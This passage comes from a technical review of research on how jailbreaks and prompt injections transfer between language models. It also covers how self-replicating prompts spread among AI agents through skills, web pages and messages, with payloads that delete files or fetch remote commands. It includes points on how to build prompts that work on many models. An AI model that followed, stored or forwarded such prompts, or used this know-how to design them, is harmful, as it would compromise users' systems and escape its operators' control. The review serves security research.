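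A later competition tested only indirect attacks, and an attack generally counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also varied by type of agent, from 4.8% for agents that called tools to 3.1% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

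The overall rate of 3.2% does not show that agents had become safer since 2025, because the models were different, attackers had to conceal the attack, and the rate was calculated differently. Participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and Dziemian and colleagues divided by all attempts, submitted or not. Dividing by the 67,634 submitted attacks would have given a rate of 12.8%.

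The attackers also saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A replicator would lack these advantages because it has to work in conversations that its author has never seen.

### Replaying the winning attacks

Participants in both competitions could adapt their attacks to the model they were attacking, so the success rates above are not transfer rates. To measure transfer, the organisers reran successful attacks on many models.

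After the 2025 competition, researchers used a stricter judge to select up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario. The set combines direct and indirect attacks, so these figures don't measure jailbreaks and injections separately. Participants had made some of the attacks for models among the 19, but attacks from the set also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

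Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful indirect attacks once on each of the 13 competition models and two others, leaving out attacks that needed images for models that cannot process them. Qwen3 VL 235B followed 53% of the attacks, Nova 1 Premier 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. The results also depended heavily on which model each attack had originally worked on.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on other models |
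|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% on all of them |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

This is close to a nested host range. Attacks that beat the most resistant model mostly work on the others too, but attacks that beat a vulnerable model rarely work on the most resistant ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the same asymmetry in the 2025 replays. It also reports that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have similar weaknesses.

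There are three reasons to treat the 44% to 81% with caution. Participants could switch models freely, so they may have developed an attack on another model before it beat Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 also failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If those scenarios were easy to attack on every model, part of the apparent transfer comes from the scenarios rather than the attacks. With only 44 attacks, a rate of 44% means 19 successes and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

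These rates should, however, be compared with how often an attack works again on the same model, not with 100%. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, the attacks often failed. The repeat success rate was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models, and similar for several of the weaker models. An attack that works on another model 45% of the time may therefore be almost as reliable there as on the original model.

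Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks from the competition that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B but on no closed model. In contrast, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and together these succeeded on 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This shows that one template can work on many models with small changes in wording, but not that any single version worked on all nine.

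### Larger and more capable models

Larger models aren't consistently more resistant to attacks. In the 2023 experiments, suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B worked nearly every time on larger Vicuna models. The verse study allows a wider comparison because it gave every model the same 1,200 rewritten requests. The table shows harmful answers within each family, starting with the smaller or less capable model.

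| Family | Harmful answers to verse |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano 1.5%, mini 3.7%, full model 6.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku 0.6%, Sonnet 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite 64.8%, Flash 65.8%, Pro 66.7% |
| Llama 4 | Scout 49.6%, Maverick 43.4% |
| Qwen3 | 32B 69.1%, Max 55.4% |
| gpt-oss | 20B 23.3%, 120B 8.9% |

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that smaller models are better at resisting attacks written as poems, perhaps because they fail to recognise the request inside the poem. The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 fit that conclusion, but the differences within Gemini 2.5 are tiny, and in the other three families the larger model did better. Qwen3 is one of those three, but its larger model did worse on the 20 handwritten poems.

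For prompt injection, the order within Claude 4.5 is reversed. Attacks in the competition succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. Sonnet was slightly more resistant to injections than Haiku, but gave about 16 times as many harmful answers to prompts written in verse. Haiku ran with extended reasoning in the competition and Sonnet did not, so the injection results don't isolate the effect of model size. Still, using the verse results to predict which of the two would be the poorer host for a self-replicating prompt could easily give the wrong answer.

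The 2025 agent competition gave mixed results on whether larger models resist attacks better. One attack template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly more robust than GPT-4o, though the organisers describe it as an order of magnitude larger.

Capability predicts resistance poorly across developers too. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model in the competition with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer and its training methods seem to matter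 more than capability, both for attacks written in verse and for prompt injection.

### Newer versions

Old attacks generally work less well on newer models, but the size of the drop varies widely. Each row below compares the same attacks on an older and a newer model from one developer.

| Attacks | Type | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of four texts, Zou and colleagues | Jailbreak | Claude Instant 1: 47.9% | Claude 2: 2.1% |
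| Any of four texts, Zou and colleagues | Jailbreak | GPT-3.5: 86.6% | GPT-4: 46.9% |
| Requests in verse, Bisconti and colleagues | Jailbreak | DeepSeek V3.1: 76.7% | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp: 71.9% |
| One template, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Attack on agents | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 58% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 50% |
| Replayed attacks, Dziemian and colleagues | Indirect injection | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |

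The two comparisons from 2023 are the hardest to interpret. Claude Instant was a smaller line than Claude 2, so size changed along with version. Success fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when all four texts are counted, but the better Vicuna suffix alone worked equally well on both, at about 34%. A minor update can also make little difference. In the verse results, success dropped by only 5 percentage points between two consecutive DeepSeek releases.

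The Gemini comparison is the most relevant to replicators because it uses indirect injections against agents. However, it overstates the gap between the two models, because the replayed set included 344 attacks that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none chosen for beating Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. If between half and all of those 344 worked again, the remaining attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro between 37% and 44% of the time, still more than twice the 16% rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

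The 16% rate covers only attacks written before people could practise on Gemini 3 Pro in the competition, so it does not show how the model would hold up against new ones. The organisers also give developers the attacks that worked on their own models, so a later version might resist those attacks without being much harder to attack in general. In the 2025 competition, newer models were only somewhat more robust than older ones. Gray Swan has repeated the injection competition several times, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

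An update can greatly reduce an attack's success without making the new version safe from a replicator. Suppose a replicator enters agents on the new version 16% of the time, 80% of accepted copies are stored, and 80% of those lead to a usable outgoing copy. The full cycle then succeeds in about 10% of contacts, still above the 4% needed in the example with five families and fast cleaning. The update also protects only agents whose operators have installed it.

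### Selected attacks and repeated tries

Replaying only successful attacks produces much higher success rates than counting every attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% in the competition to 45% in the replay, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, both roughly fivefold increases. The replay rates overstate the risk from an average attempt, but they are probably the better guide to the risk from a self-replicating prompt, because its author could test many texts and release only one that works.

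However, the transfer rates would probably have been higher if the set had contained equal numbers of attacks written for each model. Attacks on resistant models transfer better, but the set contains more attacks on weaker models because more of those had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone accounts for 344 attacks, almost eight times as many as Opus 4.5.

Repeated attempts also raise success rates, apart from the effect of selection. In the 2025 replays, one attack caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks did so in nearly all of them for most models. If ten independent attacks each worked in 20% of scenarios, at least one would succeed in 89% of them. The result for ten attacks is therefore weak evidence that any one of them transfers well. For an agent, meeting the same replicator ten times is also different from facing ten different attacks.

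A few texts may also transfer much better than average. Gemini 3 Pro's 16% is about 430 successes among the 2,679 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, so those 430 could be attacks that nearly always work on Gemini 3 Pro, or a chance sample from a larger number that work occasionally. If they nearly always work, a replicator built on one of them could spread to Gemini 3 Pro far more easily than the 16% average suggests.

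## Experiments on why some attacks transfer

Success rates from competitions show which attacks work on which models, but not why. Researchers have looked for explanations inside open models, where they can record the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. If a measurable similarity between two models predicts transfer, it could also help predict whether a self-replicating prompt can spread between them when nobody has tested it on both.

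### Similar models and strong attacks

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. An attack's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and the attack counts as a success if the best answer scores at least 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores covered the full scale, so testing a single answer could easily miss a weakness.

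To compare two models, Angell and colleagues needed a measure of how alike they are inside. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The lists of two models can differ in length, and a given position need not mean the same thing in both. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave all the models the same 10,000 harmless prompts, took the representation about four-fifths of the way through the layers, and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt. If two models agree on x of the 100 neighbours on average, their similarity is

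x / (200 − x).

Agreement on 50 neighbours gives a similarity of 0.33. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which corresponds to agreement on 67.

Angell and colleagues then checked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that an attack that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than one that failed. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Strength predicted success better when the models were more similar, and no highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Dissimilar pairs varied widely, and strength was a good predictor for some of them too. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the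 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The AUROC can be close to 1 even if only a handful of attacks work on the target, as long as those were the strongest ones on the source model. It is therefore not a transfer rate and cannot supply the infection chances needed to calculate R0. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, which hides any asymmetry like the one Dziemian and colleagues found when they replayed competition attacks.

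A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would refuse harmful ones only afterwards. Angell replied that similarity on harmless prompts is a weaker kind of similarity, which makes a correlation with jailbreak success more striking. The objection still matters for model updates, because a new version could be nearly identical to the old one by this measure and refuse far more often.

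### Making two models more alike

A third factor, such as similar safety training within a model family, could explain a correlation between similarity and transfer. Angell and colleagues tested this by making models more alike and checking whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's answers. The teacher was the target, and the student was the model they would use to prepare attacks.

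In three distillations, each between different model families, the students trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of their own refusals to preserve their safeguards. The teacher never received a harmful request. When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to an increase from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation. This was true of both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new suffixes optimised on the student.

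This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, but it does not isolate similarity as the cause. Distillation may have changed other things about the student, including which attacks counted as strong on it. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. The sample was also small, with three pairs and one training recipe.

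The result fits Zou and colleagues' guess that their suffixes worked on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT outputs. Two models from different developers may therefore share weaknesses if one was trained on the other's outputs, so counting developers could overstate how diverse a population of models is.

### Ordinary language and ciphers

The later version of the work, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026), also found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. A persona-style attack wraps the request in ordinary language, such as a role for the model to play or an appeal to authority. A cipher-based attack changes the characters, for instance by removing the vowels or encoding the text. Angell and his co-authors propose that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models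 share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

A simpler explanation for some of the failures is that the model misunderstood the request rather than resisting the attack. Angell described a model that received a request written without vowels, misunderstood it and gave harmless advice about remote access. If such misunderstandings are common, cipher attacks could transfer more widely as models get better at decoding them.

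Attacks written in natural language do not always transfer either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mostly resisted Bisconti and colleagues' requests in verse. Models may need to understand an attack's text in the same way for it to transfer, but developers can still train them to respond to it differently.

### The refusal direction

Part of a model's refusal response is visible in its internal activity. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues recorded this activity in several open models on harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference is called the refusal direction. Subtracting it from a model's activity makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

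Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study the near-gibberish suffixes that Zou and colleagues introduced. They tested Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests, with 10,000 suffixes for each of the first two models and 100 for each of the others. Let v be the refusal direction, a the model's activity on the request alone, and b its activity once the suffix is added. Three properties went with successful transfer:

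- Refusal connectivity, a · v, is how strongly the bare request activates refusal. Suffixes generally transferred less well to requests with high values.
- Suffix push, a · v − b · v, is how far the suffix moves the activity back along the refusal direction. A larger push generally went with more transfer.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activity in all other directions. Larger shifts also went with more transfer.

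Ball and colleagues analysed the three properties together and found that suffix push had the largest effect. With the other two held at their averages, raising push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 12 on Qwen, 4 on Llama 2, 3 on Vicuna and 2 on Llama 3.2. Similarity of meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix written for one would work on the other. The three properties left much of the variation unexplained, especially on Vicuna.

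Most of these results concern transfer between requests on a single model. A replicator needs this kind of transfer because it has to work in many different conversations, but the results provide little evidence about which models it could spread to. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes optimised on Llama, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The competition replays showed the same asymmetry. The three properties predicted the success of Llama's suffixes on Qwen much as they did for Qwen's own suffixes. No property had a statistically significant effect on transfer from Qwen to Llama, probably because so few suffixes worked.

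Ball and colleagues also changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. The success rate across 40,000 request-suffix combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but fell to 0.9% when the search favoured push too heavily. The improvement is evidence that push affects success, though the effect is modest.

It is unclear how much the refusal direction matters for replicators. A request for a seemingly legitimate settings change, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' replicator, may barely activate refusal, leaving little for a suffix to suppress. Whether the model follows the request would then depend more on how it separates instructions from data. Neither Angell's experiments nor the suffix study tested this.

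### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If many kinds of attack work the same way inside a model, training against one kind might protect against others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured how jailbreaks of one type shift a model's internal activity compared with the bare request, and called the average shift a jailbreak vector. Using one type's vector to counteract the shift also made jailbreaks of quite different types less successful, so they conclude that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. They suggest that jailbreaks work by suppressing the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, and they found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened this signal.

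A result presented at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop seems to suggest the opposite. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise successful jailbreaks. The probes often failed on types of attack missing from their training data.

The two findings are compatible if a jailbreak's effect has a shared part and a part specific to its type. Counteracting the shared part could stop many attacks, while a probe might learn to rely on the specific part because it is easier to detect in the training examples. A monitor trained on known replicators could then miss a new kind, even one that works in much the same way.

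Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's result suggests that several jailbreak prompts can exploit the same weakness in one model. Whether a single prompt can exploit that weakness in several models is a separate question, and depends on how each model represents the prompt.

### Why adversarial images rarely transfer

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, usually by converting each image into numbers that a language model can process. An attacker can optimise small changes to an image's pixels until the model complies with harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that such images worked on the models they were optimised on but almost never on others. Optimising an image on eight diverse models did not help. Optimising it on larger groups of models that closely resembled a chosen target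 did improve transfer to that target, according to the abstract listed by MATS, a research and education programme.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between text and image attacks to where each enters the model. Every model receives text in the same form, but an adversarial image in effect acts on numbers inside the model, which depend on that model's own projector. So attacks on the shared input can transfer, but attacks on internal representations generally do so only if the models' representations align.

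They illustrate this with two simple networks that give the same output for every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. In the second, a matrix Q rotates the representation, and the weights rotate to match. Any change to x has exactly the same effect on both. If an attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the output of the first network changes by w · δ and that of the second by w · Qδ. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is about

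√(2 / (πH)).

With 4,096 dimensions, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that is 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so this figure is only an illustration.

In this example, Angell and colleagues' measure would give the two networks a similarity of 1, because a rotation leaves every prompt's nearest neighbours unchanged. That score correctly predicts that the networks would share every text attack, but it doesn't predict that an attack on the internal numbers would almost never carry over.

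Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. They optimised text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models built on the same language model. The choice of vision encoder made little difference, but this test used no images. Gupta and colleagues then optimised the projector's output instead of the image, and these attacks transferred, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle. An attacker could not use this method directly, because an image sent to a different model would pass through a different projector.

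All of these vision-language models use the adapter design. Another team found no transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Chameleon models also represent images too differently from one another, but they did not test this. Their explanation also concerns optimised pixel changes, and a picture of legible words might behave more like text, since a model has to read the words.

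### Attacks tied to one base model

Gupta and colleagues found a similar limit in language models. They optimised soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed to a model in place of words, to act as jailbreaks. These overwhelmingly failed on independently developed models, even ones whose representations had the same length. But soft prompts transferred consistently, often with no loss of success, among a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 12 checkpoints from training it further on three datasets. The cosine similarity of representations, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged above 0.9 for every pair of these 13 models, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

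*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a shared base model also makes it easier to predict which text jailbreaks will transfer. Probes on the representations of Llama2-7b-chat were used to predict whether a jailbreak would also work on an unseen fine-tuned descendant. Predictions from the deeper layers were right about 75% of the time or more. An attacker could therefore use a public base model to choose jailbreaks for private models built on it. Models that companies make by fine-tuning the same open model on their own data may be much less diverse than one would expect from their number.

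The narrowest case may be subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it generate number sequences that never mention cats. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Gemma-3-4B. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model instead of changing all its values.

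Several families are thus susceptible, but a signal from one family may not work on another. The numbers contain nothing about cats that an unrelated model could read, so the signal probably works only if teacher and student share a base model or are at least very closely related. In this experiment, the transfer also required training the student on the teacher's output. An ordinary agent does not change its model's weights by reading a message, so a replicator could use this route only where developers train models on text that infected agents wrote.

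### Which replicators should have wide host ranges

None of these experiments tested a replicator, so any conclusions about host range are inferences. A replicator in plain language that presents copying as a normal part of the agent's work should have the widest potential range, because any capable model can understand it and developers generally train models to help with such requests. Its actual range would exclude models whose developers had trained them to distrust instructions found in data.

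Self-replicating prompts that depend on a gibberish suffix should spread to a narrower and less predictable range of models. They should spread best among models that are related or have learned from one another. Optimised images, like the infectious images in the *Agent Smith* experiment, should have an even narrower range, and may spread little beyond models with the same or a very similar projector. Soft prompts could not spread through ordinary messages, because an agent that receives text cannot load them.

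The pattern of host ranges would probably differ as well. If models understand a plain-language replicator in much the same way and differ mainly in how readily they comply, host ranges should be roughly nested, so that most models infected by a weak replicator would also be infected by a stronger one. If an attack depends on internal details that only related models share, host ranges should be modular, with each attack spreading mainly within one group of related models. A mix of model families would then be a much better barrier against infectious images than against persuasive text.

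Copying could either reinforce or offset these differences. A plain-language replicator can survive some rewording, but a suffix may stop working if an agent changes a few characters. An agent can forward an image file unchanged, so within its narrow range, an infectious image might spread more reliably than text that agents have to write out again at every step.

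## Self-replicating prompts tested on one host model at a time

Research on ordinary jailbreaks suggests that replicators written in plain language should infect many kinds of model. Several groups have tested this by giving replicators to agents and checking whether the agents passed them on.

The first tests covered few models. The Morris II tests used Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, an open model that reads images as well as text. Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The email database in the Morris II tests also helped the prompt spread by storing incoming text word for word. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that the software does the copying in such systems, so the prompt doesn't have to persuade the agent of anything.

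Three studies from 2026 tested more models, and newer ones, one at a time. They show how well a self-replicating prompt spreads among agents that share a model, but not whether it crosses from one model to another within a population.

### One attack on five models

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang and colleagues combined three carriers with three payloads and ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in all. The carriers were a web page, an installable skill and a direct message. The payloads collected information about the computer, wasted its processing power or fetched further commands from the attacker's server. The table shows how often the whole cycle succeeded, from persistence to sending the text on.

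| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The prompts replicated on all five models, but how much the models differed depended on whether the prompt arrived by direct message or as a skill. Success by direct message ranged from 31% to 96%, while four of the models were within 4 percentage points of each other by skill. A population that mixed those four would be close to a monoculture for a replicator that travels as a skill, but much less so for one that travels by direct message. GLM-5 completed the cycle in 90% of trials with a skill and 39% with a message, so its resistance depends a lot on where the text comes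 from. Zhang and colleagues explain that a skill's setup instructions bypass the distrust agents show towards messages.

Most of the difference between models came from the first step, in which the text had to persist in an agent's settings. It did so in 96% of trials on Minimax, 92% on DeepSeek, and 64% to 66% on the other three. Once the text was in the settings, Kimi completed the cycle 62% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the other four models. Kimi often stored the text and later refused to run the commands in it.

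The full-cycle rates understate how suitable these models are as hosts, because they exclude agents that pass the text on without running the payload, which Zhang and colleagues call "asymptomatic carriers". Agents sent the text on in 95% of trials on Minimax, 89% on DeepSeek, 64% on Nemotron, 63% on GLM-5 and 55% on Kimi. However, these trials checked only whether the agent sent the text, not whether another agent accepted it.

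Zhang and colleagues conclude that success does not depend on the payload, since the three payloads had average success rates of 69%, 62% and 57%. But the rates differed widely between payloads on individual models. GLM-5 completed the cycle in 62% of direct-message trials with the payload that gathered information and 16% with the one that fetched remote commands. The payload that wasted resources succeeded in 88% of web-page trials on DeepSeek and 42% on Minimax, while the one that fetched commands succeeded in 60% on DeepSeek and 90% on Minimax.

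This reversal has more to do with running the payload than with replication, so it is weak evidence against a nested host range. In the web-page trials with the resource-wasting payload, Minimax sent the text on in 78% of trials but completed the cycle in 42%.

The researchers also followed 90 infection chains for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when the prompt spread by skill, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. They appear to have run these chains on Minimax, their default model and the most compliant one, so the results may not hold for Kimi or GLM-5.

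None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The attack also used fixed wording, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach might change how the models compare. Their projection of an outbreak among 40,000 agents gives every agent the same chance of infection, even in the curve based on the average of all five models, so it cannot show what happens when agents run different models.

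### Replicators evolved on one model

Papadopoulos and colleagues developed their replicators by artificial selection. A language model wrote candidate texts, the researchers measured how well each spread among agents, and the model then revised the most successful ones. Some texts promoted one of two benign ideologies (the welfare of AI systems and the conservation of whales) or one of two harmful ones (the supremacy of AI over humans and the dominance of one country). Others called for one of four actions: creating a file promoting a cryptocurrency, secretly marking files in a code repository, deleting a user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source.

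The main test was a chain of short meetings in which an infected agent and a clean one, both running the same model, could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the context of the newly infected agents, so that the replicator survived only in their files, and introduced them to new clean agents. Because the number of infected agents could grow exponentially, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the agents infected at the previous hop. They estimated the chance of infection at each hop from the share of meetings that led to one. For the action payloads, they counted an agent as infected if its files contained the payload and were likely to make the agent spread the text when it next started.

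Each new host has to infect the next one, so the test measures how easily a model is infected and how well it infects others, without separating the two. If a model has few infections, its agents may be hard to persuade or poor at persuading others.

The researchers evolved the action payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it was more resistant than Gemini 3 Flash. The finished payloads usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but less so when agents had an empty personality file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers placed a payload in its personality file, it refused to spread the payload, deleted the text and warned the other agent. Attempts to evolve even harmless action payloads against Sonnet failed.

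Haiku's resistance depended on what the text asked for. Benign ideologies spread among Haiku agents, but overtly misaligned ones did not, even when the researchers tried to evolve them on Haiku. The researchers therefore evolved the misaligned texts on Gemini 3 Flash. Trying to evolve a payload that steals secrets also failed on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

A second test used teams of six agents working on a coding project, with one agent infected from the start. A text promoting AI supremacy persuaded agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but none running Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. With the benign text about AI welfare, agents running every model except DeepSeek V3.2 recorded the idea in memory, even those running Sonnet, which was immune in the chains. The DeepSeek agents apparently did not because they lacked the ability.

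The team test counted agents that adopted the idea, whether or not they passed it on. In many teams, the first infected agent could message everyone and did most of the spreading itself. When the researchers let it contact only one teammate, who had to convince the rest, adoption fell sharply. Sonnet may therefore adopt the idea of AI welfare without spreading it.

### A partly nested pattern

The results from *Mind Viruses* resemble a nested host range. Sonnet was the most resistant model, Haiku and GPT-5.4 were in the middle, and Gemini 3 Flash was an easy host.

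| Replicator | Evolved on | Worked on | Failed or nearly failed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four action payloads, in chains | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, usually Gemini 3 Flash | Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AI supremacy, in coding teams | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B | Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 |

Texts that infected Haiku usually infected Gemini 3 Flash too, but texts made for Gemini 3 Flash often failed on Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they replayed prompt injections. If it holds for replicators in general, an attacker who wants a text to infect many models would do better to develop it on a resistant one.

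The evidence for nesting is limited. The researchers evolved texts on only two models, and the texts made for Gemini carried more objectionable content than those made for Haiku. Haiku may therefore have rejected the Gemini texts for their content rather than their method of spreading. To test which explanation is right, the researchers would have to evolve texts with the same payload on each model and then run every text on every model.

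Which models were more resistant also depended on the payload. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the AI supremacy payload, which Haiku and GPT-5.4 rejected, but failed to record the AI welfare payload, which they accepted. Changes in wording also affected the models differently. Many of the evolved texts shared themes such as consciousness and the persistence of memory, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the action payloads without them. The rewritten cryptocurrency text spread far less on Gemini 3 Flash, with no comparable drop on Haiku, while the rewritten installation script text did much better on Haiku. If the models differed only in overall resistance, each rewrite should have helped or hurt on both.

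### Changes along the chain

A replicator can keep spreading after it has lost its original content. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran ideological texts through chains of up to ten hops. Some texts stayed mostly intact, but others drifted and still infected new agents as often as before. A text about American technological dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on their Linux servers. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only the practice of agents acknowledging one another. Agents reworded the texts and blended them with their existing instructions, which often made the message more acceptable to the next agent.

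The action payloads changed less because they included an instruction to copy the text exactly. Their average infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. Agents also spread the text more when they saved it in their personality file, which the software adds to the system prompt. About 88% of infected agents did this, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and infected only 17%, mainly because they did not try to pass it on after restarting.

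In a longer test, all four action payloads survived 20 hops. For two of them, most surviving copies were identical to the original, while the other two accumulated changes. When tested in single meetings, some of the surviving variants spread better than the originals. A replicator can therefore adapt without an attacker revising it, at least in an artificial test where it can survive only through the personality file.

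Because every agent in a chain ran the same model, selection favoured whatever worked on that model. A variant that improved this way might do better or worse on other models, and these chains cannot show which. If a misaligned text drifted into a milder version, that version might infect models that rejected the original, but it would carry less of what the attacker wanted to spread.

### The same model in different software

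How well a model hosts a self-replicating prompt can depend on the agent program it runs in. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 60 trials with Hermes Agent, an open-source program developed independently of OpenClaw. Every trial used Minimax-M2.5 as the model and a skill as the carrier. The full cycle succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw. Persistence fell to 77% and execution to 67%, but agents still sent the text on in 78% of trials.

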